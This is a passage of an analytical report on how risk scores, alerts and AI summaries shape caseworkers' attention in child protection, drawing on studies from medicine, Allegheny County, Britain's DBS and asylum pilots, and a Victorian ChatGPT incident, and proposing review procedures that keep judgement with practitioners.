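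Check prompts offer only a partial compromise. People who object to ranking families can still accept a reminder that the agency's own visit is late, but those who think agencies investigate too many families may not want software that makes investigations more thorough. Supporters of scores can point to the Colorado trial and ask for comparable evidence about prompts. If Grimon and Mills are right that the score helped by condensing a long history, a good set of dated facts might do the same without rating anyone. An agency could test this by giving some teams the score, others the prompts and the rest neither, then comparing the children's hospital records.

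## When should an alert appear, and how strongly should it push?

An agency that shows scores or check prompts to its staff has to decide when they appear, how many to send, what they look like and how hard they are to override. Hardly any studies have compared these choices in casework. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and online experiments with members of the public.

### Before or after the first judgement

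A caseworker can see the software's output before she forms a view, while she is still working, or after she has written down a provisional decision. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the first and last of these on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage and marked those at 60 percent or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw the output only after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

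The radiologists who saw the output at once reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for those who gave their own answer first. The flag's influence is clearest near the threshold, where the AI's confidence was almost the same for flagged and unflagged findings. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. An early flag therefore made radiologists more likely to report the findings it marked. It may also have made them less likely to report findings just below the threshold, though the difference between 20 and 25 percent could be due to chance.

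Answering before seeing the AI's output made radiologists much less likely to follow it. The eight who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they rejected a lot of good advice. Overall accuracy was still almost the same, at 90 percent for this group and 91 percent for those who saw the output at once, because the latter followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the times varied so much that a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

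In a later analysis of the same data, the order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care. That is encouraging for child protection, but Fogliato and colleagues had not planned the analysis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

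When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its advice immediately, 27 percent with the three slower designs, and 49 percent with no AI. The slower designs therefore prevented only some of the errors caused by the wrong advice, and none of the three was clearly better than the others.

People using the slower designs were about as accurate overall as those who saw the advice immediately (57 and 56 percent). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 percent. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only participants who enjoyed demanding mental work made significantly fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong, so an agency can't assume that a pause will make every caseworker think harder.

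Showing the AI's view first may be better when the AI is more accurate than the professional. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 American doctors. Some consulted a version of GPT-4 from the start, and others only after writing their own answers. Doctors scored an average of 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they consulted it second and 85 percent when they consulted it first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but doctors who started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

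The trial also found that the doctor's answers influenced the chatbot's second opinion, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's own list in 48 percent of the cases where it had received them, and in 3 percent where it had not. An agency that wants an independent check should therefore run the software before the caseworker enters her view, and hide the result until she has.

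Public agencies often show officials the AI's assessment before they have made their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the system's assessment and then confirm or change it, without recording a judgement of their own. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer to the system, since the second covers only high-risk ratings. But when Agudo and colleagues had laypeople judge invented defendants, wrong AI assessments did more damage if people saw them before making their own judgement.

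The evidence is mixed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five doctors who worked in sequence with an AI agent agreed with it more than six who consulted it as they went along, but the groups were tiny and the second included trainees. There is also little evidence that thinking first builds skill. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practised checking health claims. About a week later, without AI, those who had looked at the evidence before the AI's answer did no better than those who had seen the answer first.

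A screening team can best protect an unflagged referral by reading the file, writing down a provisional decision with a reason, and only then opening the score, so that a low score can't cut the reading short. The drawback is that the team will probably ignore some good advice, as teams in Douglas County seem to have done when they saw the score late. The agency could reduce this problem by showing facts and their dates early and holding back only the score. For example, if a court order bars the father from Ruby's home, the team needs to know this before it forms a view.

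This safeguard works only for cases that someone reviews. When software chooses which open cases a supervisor reviews, she never forms a first judgement about the rest.

### How many alerts staff can handle

Hospitals have long struggled with too many alerts. Their prescribing software warns about allergies, unusual doses and drug interactions, and doctors override most of the warnings. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49 to 96 percent for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87 percent.

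Alert fatigue can develop as overriding false alarms becomes a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* finds that each additional warning about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes made an override more likely. Many of these alerts may have concerned drugs that the patient had already taken without trouble. A caseworker who sees the same "four earlier referrals" banner every time she opens Ruby's file would have a similar reason to stop reading it.

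Overriding a false alarm is the right response, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are missing anything. The same review describes a medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. A doctor could override 92 percent of the alerts by dismissing only the 44 insignificant ones, or by dismissing alerts without reading them and missing nearly all of the four. To tell the difference, a hospital has to check whether doctors overrode the alerts that mattered.

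The medical centre withdrew its system and introduced a more selective one with 75 percent fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily. Hospitals may be able to cut the number of alerts substantially by fixing a few rules. At one institution described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 11 of about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

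Another approach is to sort alerts into tiers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three tiers:

| Tier | Alerts | Share of prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The tiers covered different kinds of problem, so the figures don't show what would happen if the hospital moved an alert from one tier to another. But more than 50,000 reminders had almost no effect on prescribing, and staff still had to see them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, finds that using tiers, requiring staff to give reasons for overrides and using software to suppress unhelpful alerts have all proved feasible, but only in single-site studies. None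 of these results shows that fewer alerts made patients safer.

A casework agency can avoid some of this by working out how many flags its staff can handle before it sets a threshold. Let $T$ be the minutes that staff have for screening each day, $N$ the number of referrals, $b$ the basic time that every referral gets and $e$ the extra time for a flagged one. The number of flags they can handle is

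$$K = \frac{T - Nb}{e}$$

Suppose a county receives 40 referrals a day and its staff have 720 minutes to review them. Giving each referral 15 minutes uses 600 minutes, and the remaining 120 are enough for an extra half hour on each of four. The county should therefore set its threshold at the score that about 10 percent of referrals reach. If it flags eight a day instead, the extra work takes 240 minutes, and the basic time for each referral falls from 15 minutes to 12. The formula protects unflagged cases because the agency sets aside their time first.

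The number of referrals that cross the threshold varies from day to day, however. If each of the 40 has a one in ten chance of crossing it, seven or more will do so on about one day in ten. The county could instead flag the four highest scores each day, which keeps the workload steady but means that a family might be flagged on a quiet day and not on a busy one. Reserving a few staff hours for busy days would be fairer, though it takes up staff time on the other days.

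Reducing the number of flags also means missing more harmed children. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, cutting the flags from 1,000 to 200 halved the number of harmed children among them, from 120 to 60. A threshold based on capacity depends only on how much time staff have. If the county hired another screener, it could flag more families, even though none of them would be in greater danger than before. Staff should know this, because otherwise they may assume that flagged families are in danger and unflagged families are safe.

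### What each format suggests about the cases left out

Four common formats can present the same prediction, and they leave staff with different impressions of the cases that don't stand out.

| Format | What staff see for a case that doesn't stand out | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | Nothing | The system has cleared it, even if it missed the threshold by one point |
| Ranked list | A place further down | It can wait |
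| Score with its probability | A small number, such as 2 in 100 | The risk is low but not zero |
| Message that interrupts work | Nothing, and no pause | There is no reason to stop |

A yes-or-no flag discards the most information. Adding a number may not solve this, because people may follow the flag anyway. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists could see the AI's confidence for every finding, so they could tell that 59 percent and 60 percent were nearly the same, but their answers still changed sharply at the point where a red triangle appeared. An agency that wants its staff to use the number should show it without a banner or colour.

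A ranked list has no official threshold, but in practice the cutoff is wherever the reader runs out of time. A supervisor with 40 open cases and time for ten will read the top ten, and if the scores hardly change, she will read the same ten next month. The agency can prevent this by moving cases up the list the longer they go without review, though some high-scoring cases will then wait longer.

Of the four formats, only a probability gives staff accurate information about an unflagged case. It can show a team that "low" still means two harmed children in every hundred such referrals. But the screen has to state which outcome the probability refers to, and teams may ignore the percentage anyway, as they seem to have done in Colorado.

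Agencies should use interruptive alerts sparingly because even an urgent one takes the caseworker away from whatever she is doing, which may be reading an unflagged file. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital staff asked for fewer, less disruptive alerts that they could customize. A pop-up is easier to justify for a fact that someone must act on today, such as a missed visit to a baby, than for a score that will be the same tomorrow.

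The safest format for unflagged cases is a plain probability of a named outcome for every case, with no banner. Staff take longer to interpret a probability than a red light, and they may miss an urgent case that a banner would have made obvious.

### Advice, defaults and the cost of disagreeing

Rittenhouse and colleagues describe how Allegheny County attaches a default or a recommendation to scores at each end of its scale. When the score is very high, the screener sees "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees to close the referral. When the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screener sees "Low Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the system recommends closing the referral. For all other referrals, the screener sees the score with no recommendation.

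McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that a recommendation can change decisions even if it contains no new information, because people fear being wrong more when they have gone against it. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may face an audit or public anger if that person commits a crime. The same mistake would have been easier to defend if the algorithm had recommended release.

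Their examples are judges and doctors, but the model also fits a screener. Let $u$ be the cost of an unnecessary investigation and $h$ the cost of closing a referral when the child is in danger. Without a recommendation, she should investigate when the chance of harm is above

$$p^* = \frac{u}{u+h}$$

If missed harm is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, $p^*$ is 10 percent. Now suppose the system recommends an investigation, and she expects an additional personal cost $d$ if she closes the referral and the child comes to harm. If the recommendation tells her something about the family, her estimate of the risk should change, but her threshold changes too:

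$$p_{\text{investigate}} = \frac{u}{u+h+d}$$

With $u = 1$, $h = 9$ and $d = 10$, the threshold falls to 5 percent. She will investigate families whose risk is between 5 and 10 percent, although she would rightly have left them alone if she had learned the same facts another way.

A recommendation to close a referral works in the other direction. If she now expects an additional cost $d$ for investigating and finding nothing, her threshold becomes

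$$p_{\text{close}} = \frac{u+d}{u+h+d}$$

Even a small value such as $d = 1$ raises the threshold from 10 to 18 percent, so she will close referrals about children whose risk is between those two figures. An agency that wants to protect children with low scores should therefore be more careful about recommending closure than about recommending investigation.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people are afraid to overrule a recommendation, it tends to distort their decisions more in uncertain cases, and can even make decisions worse than having no algorithm. They propose that the system should less often give the recommendation people are afraid to overrule, and should show "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't test it on real decision-makers.

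An explicit "don't know" differs from the absence of a flag. If a system can only flag a referral or show nothing, staff can take the absence of a flag as advice to close the referral. With a third message, such as "The records are inconclusive", staff would know that the decision is theirs. Allegheny's middle range comes close to this, since it shows a number without a recommendation.

Softer wording may also help, but it can still do harm. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared an AI that recommended a treatment with versions that only listed options to consider or options to avoid. The list of options to avoid changed decisions least, but when it wrongly included good plans, the share of decisions in favour of those plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

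Defaults may have benefits. In Allegheny, false negatives (measured by later removals) fell and racial gaps narrowed, and both changes came mainly from high-scoring referrals. But an agency that adopts a default without adding staff should expect to investigate fewer low-scoring families, because the additional investigations of high-scoring families will replace others.

A default doesn't have to depend on a score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes an older rule about field screens, which are checks on a child's safety before staff decide whether to investigate. The county used to require one before staff could close any referral involving a child aged six or younger, because most deaths and critical incidents happen in that age group. When it introduced the risk score,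 it limited this rule to allegations affecting children aged three or younger. It also added field screens for children schooled at home or online and for families who reached a fourth referral in two years without an investigation.

Under the new rules, age alone no longer triggers a field screen for a five-year-old with a low score. About 5 percent of the children whose referrals the county closed between 2010 and 2014 entered foster care within two years, so some closed referrals involved children with serious problems.

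Rules like these protect unflagged cases better than any wording on the screen, because they apply whatever the model predicts. An agency could combine them with scores that carry no recommendation to close. Each field screen takes staff time and intrudes on a family, and most screens of low-scoring families will find no danger. If the agency also dropped the default for high scores, it would lose what may have been the most effective part of Allegheny's system.

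### What explanations fix

Explanations have done little to stop people from following wrong advice, though developers often add them in response to worries about deference. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the participants who did worst on wrong advice had all been shown an explanation. Telling them how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

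Results from professionals aren't much better. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzes a study in which clinicians assessed possible melanomas. Compared with working alone, their results improved by 0.084 with AI support and by 0.071 with AI support and explanations. The explanations added no detectable benefit, and they take time to read.

Explanations can still help with the narrower task of finding a wrong or outdated fact. If the screen shows that Ruby's score depends mainly on four referrals about her father, a worker who knows he has moved out can give the score less weight. Ruby's mother could also use the explanation to challenge the score.

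Explanations are least useful for unflagged cases. Most systems explain only their flags, and an explanation of a low score would still list only the information the model used. Daniel's might read "one earlier referral, closed", which is true but makes the low score look well founded. The explanation would also need to note that the score doesn't account for this week's call from his teacher.

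## Can an AI summary of a case file narrow attention as a flag does?

An AI summary of a case file can narrow attention without scoring anyone, because a caseworker may never see the facts it leaves out. Suppose Ruby's file also contains a line from her nursery, "Dad did pickup today", dated 22 September. A short summary might read: "Four earlier referrals, all about the father. A court order has barred him from the home since July." All of this is true, but a team that read only the summary would probably think Ruby had become safer. As with an unflagged case, nothing draws attention to the nursery's line, though nobody has judged it unimportant.

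Omissions from a summary are harder to notice than missing flags. A supervisor with 40 open cases and ten flags knows that 30 cases have no flag, but a caseworker reading Ruby's summary can't tell that a line is missing, because the page looks complete without it. Invented facts are easier to catch, because a caseworker who doubts one can check the file.

### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps Britain's lists of the almost 110,000 people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer certain staff to the DBS, and every online referral now comes with an AI summary. Illingworth (2026) describes the tool in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quoting the entry the DBS published in the government's register of algorithms in October 2026. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens the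 case, with a citation for each point. About 16 caseworkers use it to sort roughly 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each.

The tool uses one model to search the evidence documents, one to write captions for images, and one to write the summary. Such searches usually turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then pick the passages closest to a question. If the question were "What risk does the father pose?", several paragraphs about his court case might rank above the nursery's line "Dad did pickup today", and the model that writes the summary would then never receive that line.

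Two automated checks test whether each statement follows from the evidence and whether the summary adds anything unsupported. Illingworth objects that neither tests whether the search found the right passages. A summary could miss a whole page and still pass both checks, with all its citations linking to the right documents.

The DBS lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk and requires caseworkers to review the source material. Illingworth doubts that telling people to rely less on a tool will work. Skitka's flight experiment supports him, since telling students to check every instruction made no measurable difference. But the DBS could have its software record whether caseworkers opened each document, which would show whether they follow the rule.

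A single line in a case file can decide what happens to a referral. The DBS guide to referrals explains that the initial assessment looks for evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and for past, present or possible future work with children or vulnerable adults. If the only sign of such work is a mention of a youth club on page 40 and the AI summary omits it, a caseworker who relies on the summary may close the case.

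After trials with fabricated data and 15 redacted cases, the DBS tested the tool on about 140 real cases. It hasn't published an accuracy figure. Even if none of the 140 summaries had contained a serious omission, the true rate could still be about 2 percent, because

$$(1 - 0.021)^{140} \approx 0.05$$

If 2.1 percent of summaries had serious omissions, a test of this size would still find none about one time in 20. With 1,200 cases a month, about 25 summaries would be seriously incomplete each month.

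### An error rate from asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office piloted a similar tool that summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker could use it and removed 9 percent for inaccuracies or missing information, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The figure doesn't separate omissions from inventions or show how many of the faults could have changed a decision.

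Decisions in the pilot were of similar quality with and without the summaries. But specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so this result doesn't show what would happen if decision-makers received all of them. The decision-makers interviewed said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people can't always tell what has influenced them.

An error rate of 9 percent is also low enough for people to stop checking. If the faults occur independently, a caseworker who carefully checks her first ten summaries has a 39 percent chance ($0.91^{10}$) of finding nothing wrong. If that happens, she might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

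Open Rights Group, a campaign group, complains in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to check the tool's output against the original material. It also says the department has refused to disclose the prompt, the written instruction that tells the model what to produce. Without the prompt, an applicant's lawyer can't find out whether the model was told to include, for example, an applicant's explanation for a contradiction. When asked in April 2026 how the department keeps faulty summaries from caseworkers, the minister, Norris, replied that decision-makers can't use the tool to decide a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). That rule prevents automated decisions, but a person can still make a bad decision from an incomplete summary.

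### AI notes of social workers' conversations

Note-taking tools can cause omissions earlier, because they help write the file itself. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record, transcribe and summarize assessments into standard templates. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the campaign group CARE, cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that puts the number of local authorities using AI transcription in social care at 85.

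The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Many social workers welcomed the time the tools saved them. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

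The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for AI transcription tools but differ widely in how reliable they think them. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute considers councils' evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch". A council that measures only the time saved won't find out what information is missing from the notes.

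Templates make some omissions more likely. If a template has headings for health, housing and school, a remark like the teacher's unease about the boyfriend may not fit under any of them. A transcript contains only speech, so if Daniel's mother glances at her boyfriend before answering each question, the social worker has to add that herself. If the council then deletes the recording, nobody can compare the note with what people said, and any later summary of the file will have the same gap. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes a review's warning that similar tools in health care may lose patients' stories and further disadvantage people who are already marginalised.

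### ChatGPT and a court report in Victoria

A summary can also include the right fact but give it the wrong meaning. This happened in the Australian state of Victoria, where a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report meant to help the Children's Court decide whether a young child needed protection. OVIC, the privacy regulator, reports in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) that the child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child.

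One part of the report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part treated the same doll as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's team manager signed off the report, which went to the court. About a week later, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors didn't change the court's decision.

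The worker told the department that they had used ChatGPT to save time and turn bullet points into full paragraphs, and that they had checked the output. OVIC doubted that the check was careful. The case also shows that a second reader can miss errors, since the manager approved a report that contained two contradictory descriptions of the doll. Fluent prose may have made the contradiction harder to see, though the investigation didn't test this.

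The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. One document praised a mother's "unwavering dedication". Another described a dirty home in great detail, down to the pizza boxes and the mildew on the bathroom walls, and someone reading it later couldn't tell which details a worker had seen. The true count could be higher or lower than 100, because the department couldn't see what staff had typed into ChatGPT and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a text was AI-generated or just poor work. They judged that the risk to a child wasn't distorted as badly in any of the other cases as it was in the court report.

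OVIC found that the department had no controls aimed specifically at such tools and ordered it to block child-protection staff from ChatGPT and similar services from November 2024 to November 2026. The ban prevents staff from sending private information to outside companies, which was one of OVIC's main concerns. The ban doesn't resolve whether an agency could safely use a tool that runs on its own computers.

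*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes research in Canada by academics and staff at a large child-welfare agency. They tested whether language models could find case notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan, such as a child growing up with parents who handle conflict well. They labelled notes by hand for comparison, and ran the models locally so that the notes didn't have to leave their control.

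The models showed some promise for pointing out progress and gaps in a case, but they failed to detect developments that take social-work training to recognize, which is where workers would most want help. The study didn't test summaries, but a summarizing tool also has to select the notes that matter. It could easily match a note that a father has finished an anger-management course to a goal about his anger. A note that the children go quiet when he comes in may matter more, but it is harder to match because it doesn't mention anger.

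### Safeguards, from the first reading to the spot check

The caseworker should start with the original allegation. For Ruby, this is the neighbour's account of the shouting, which takes a minute or two to read. People tend to follow a system's output less when they form their own view before seeing it, and the same probably applies to summaries. The DBS summary appears as soon as a caseworker opens a case. A safer design would hide it until they have opened the referral.

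Each statement in the summary should link to the exact page it came from. The designers of the asylum tool left out source references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Links make it easy to catch an invented fact or a misread sentence, but they don't help anyone find a fact that the summary leaves out.

To expose omissions, the summary needs to list what it doesn't cover. Ordinary software can make this list by recording which files it couldn't read and which pages the summary doesn't cite. The list for Ruby's file might read: "Not used: nursery log, 12 pages, latest entry 22 September. Not readable: one handwritten letter." The caseworker still has to decide whether to open the log, but she knows it exists and is recent. In a long file, most pages will be on the list, so the newest documents and those from people outside the agency should come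 first.

The summary should also keep contradictions. A court order of 9 July bars the father from the home, but the nursery recorded on 22 September that he collected Ruby. The caseworker needs both records with their dates, rather than the sentence "The father is no longer involved". Both records can be true, because an order about the home may not cover the nursery. In the Victorian case, putting the two descriptions of the doll side by side would have made the mistake obvious. This safeguard works only if the tool has found both records.

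Finally, someone should compare a sample of summaries with the full files. The checker should read the file first and write down the facts that matter for the decision, because reading the summary first could lead her to overlook whatever it leaves out. The sample should include cases the agency closed after a first look, since a serious omission is most likely to go unnoticed there. The DBS plans to sample cases for quality, but a check that only confirms that a summary's statements are accurate would miss omissions.

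### Time saved and what people miss on their own

Decision-makers in the asylum pilot reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster with the summaries, a saving of 32 percent. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The estimate relies on times staff logged themselves and doesn't count the specialists' work in reviewing every summary. If an agency checked one summary in ten against the full transcript, at 72 minutes each, the checks would add an average of about seven minutes per case, leaving 16 of the 23 minutes saved. Checking every summary this way would take longer than working without them.

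People who work without a summary miss things too. The Canadian study cites research showing that caseworkers struggle to find the main issues in dense case notes. The Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026) describes similar trouble in the British probation service, which adds more than 40 million entries to its records each year. Staff often searched for one related word after another, such as "smoking" and then "cigarettes", because they feared missing an entry that a colleague had worded differently.

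Whether a summary helps depends on how it compares with the reading that staff would otherwise do. Let $r$ be the chance that a caseworker notices a decisive fact when she reads the file, $k$ the chance that the summary includes it, and $q$ the chance that she reads the file anyway after a summary that leaves it out. If she always notices what is in the summary, the chance that she learns the fact is

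$$k + (1-k)\,q\,r$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a summary includes 80 percent of the decisive facts in a case file. A hurried caseworker who would have noticed 70 percent on her own is better off with the summary, even if she never opens the file. A careful caseworker who would have noticed 90 percent is worse off unless she reads the file more than half the time. This calculation assumes that she reads the file as carefully after a summary as she would without one, and the eye-tracking studies of radiologists give some reason to doubt that.

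A shared summary also removes some of the protection that colleagues provide. If two caseworkers each independently miss 30 percent of decisive facts, both will miss the same fact only 9 percent of the time. If they rely on the same summary and it omits 20 percent of those facts, both will miss that 20 percent. A screening team therefore has more to lose from a summary than someone working alone. The team can limit the loss by having one member read the file without the summary.

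Better search can save time without writing a new account of the family. Since October 2025, the probation service's search has recognized misspellings, acronyms and related terms, so a search for "fire" is more likely to find entries about arson. It can still miss relevant entries, but the practitioner chooses what to look for. A legal opinion on the asylum tools, reported by the immigration-law service EIN, similarly distinguishes indexing existing material from creating new text for a decision-maker to consider.

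A summary is probably safest for someone who has already read the file. Users in the asylum pilot said the summaries refreshed their memory of a case, and someone who knows the case might notice if something is missing. Ruby's screening team has never met her family and has about fifteen minutes, so it would benefit most from a summary but is least able to tell what the summary leaves out.

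## Which case-review procedures keep the judgement with practitioners?

A caseworker who reads the whole file can still hold on to a mistaken first impression. In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, Munro (1999) analysed 45 reports of British child-abuse inquiries from 1973 to 1994, before agencies had predictive models. A quarter of the reports contained no criticism of anyone. In the rest, the most persistent criticism was that professionals were slow to revise their view of a family.

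In 14 of the cases, staff had looked into an allegation and concluded that it was unfounded or that the risk was low. Further allegations followed in all 14, and staff investigated them poorly. One social worker decided after a first report that there was no cause for concern about a girl called Leanne White, then ignored reports from two other sets of neighbours.

Each later report can look weak by itself. Suppose a child has a 5 percent chance of being in serious danger, and a neighbour is twice as likely to make a report when the danger is real. Three independent reports multiply the odds by $2^3 = 8$, which raises the chance to 30 percent. A worker who compares each report only with her settled view of the family may dismiss all three.

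Staff were also more sceptical of evidence that contradicted them. Ten of the inquiries discussed how social workers had judged a child's own account. Seven children denied abuse or supported their parents' story, and the social workers believed all seven, although the inquiries concluded that six had been lying. The other three children truthfully said that someone was abusing them, and the social workers believed none of them.

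Sixteen reports criticized staff for neglecting the family's history, and in eight cases social workers hadn't looked at their own files. A risk score could help, because most of these models summarize that history. But it could also make staff slower to change their minds, since a low score based on a short history gives them another reason to discount a neighbour's call.

Inquiries examine cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often the same habits did no harm. Two of the 45 reports concerned the opposite mistake, removing large numbers of children in Cleveland and Orkney on suspicion of sexual abuse. Those inquiries also found that staff had been overconfident in their first assessments.

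### Procedures that make it easier to change one's mind

Many agencies rely on a team to correct an individual's mistakes. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) examines two county agencies where a supervisor opens the tool's output during a team meeting. The team compares the prediction with the referral and the family's history and then decides as a group, sometimes against the prediction. The larger Colorado trial suggests a score can help in this setting.

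But teams can settle on one view too quickly. Munro cites research in which professionals differed widely when they assessed written examples of abuse cases, and other research which found that open conflict was rare at real case conferences. Some people at those conferences probably disagreed but kept quiet.

To bring out such disagreements, each member of Daniel's team could write down a provisional decision and a reason before anyone speaks, and the facilitator could read them all out. If one of the four had written "investigate" because of the boyfriend, the others would have to answer her point before closing the referral.

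Munro thinks one-to-one supervision may be a better place than a case conference to question a judgement, because a worker can admit doubts more safely there. A supervisor who asks "Are you confident?" will usually hear "yes", and would learn more by asking what would change the worker's mind.

Suppose Daniel's caseworker believes that his mother is coping and only lacks childcare. She might say she would reconsider if Mia had missed her last health check, if Daniel still came to school hungry after the childcare began, or if anyone else reported a concern about the boyfriend. The supervisor writes down these three conditions and a review date. If a neighbour calls about the boyfriend a week later, the caseworker will find the call harder to dismiss because she has already agreed that it would matter.

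There is little evidence on whether supervision protects children. Carpenter, Webb and Bostock reviewed child welfare research in *The surprisingly weak evidence base for supervision* (2013) and found studies that linked supervision to workers' job satisfaction and retention, but hardly anything on its effects on families.

Munro also recommends that workers argue the opposite case. She cites a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which thinking of reasons why one might be wrong was the most effective way to reduce overconfidence. People find it easier to think of facts that fit a belief than facts that refute it, and arguing the other side puts this habit to use. The experiment didn't involve casework, where the relevant facts may not be in anyone's memory, so a written version should also state where to look for them. For Daniel, it might look like this:

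| Explanation | What the caseworker would expect if it were true | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| His mother works nights and can't find childcare | He is hungry only after her night shifts | Her rota and the school's notes |
| The boyfriend frightens the children | Daniel changed when the boyfriend arrived | School records from before and after, and a talk with Daniel alone |
| Daniel is wrong about who is at home | Another adult is there at night | The other adult, and an evening visit |

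More than one of these can be true. A caseworker who wrote down only the first would have less reason to speak to Daniel alone.

A second reader helps most if she reaches her own view. She should review the case without seeing the first worker's conclusion or the score, and before the agency acts on the decision.

The last procedure is to record the reasons for decisions. If an agency asks for reasons only when staff override the system, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Asking for a reason either way removes that difference, provided the reason is a fact about the case. "Score 4, no concerns" wouldn't be enough to close Daniel's referral, but "his aunt has moved in and is there every night" might be. People can write a plausible reason for a decision they made on other grounds, so these records don't prove why anyone made a decision. But a worker who has to write a reason may notice that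 she doesn't have one, and a reviewer can check whether the aunt moved in.

### Rapid Safety Feedback in Florida

The non-profit Eckerd built its Rapid Safety Feedback programme around a second reader. In 2012, Eckerd took over child-welfare services in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, after nine children died from maltreatment in three years. Lindert (2016), in *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*, told Congress on Eckerd's behalf that its staff reviewed all 1,500 open cases. They found that the deaths had features in common, such as a child under three, a parent's unmarried partner in the home, and a history of drug abuse. They also found weak casework, including poor safety plans and too few home visits.

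*Los Angeles Eyes Florida's Child Fatality Prevention System*, an early account in The Chronicle of Social Change, describes a simple rule for choosing cases. Each quarter, Eckerd reviewed about 175 cases of very young children who were still living at home. By 2016, a predictive model from Mindshare Technology was selecting the cases that most resembled earlier cases in which a child had died. The early rule was cruder, but it meant that no child in the most vulnerable age group missed a review because of a low score.

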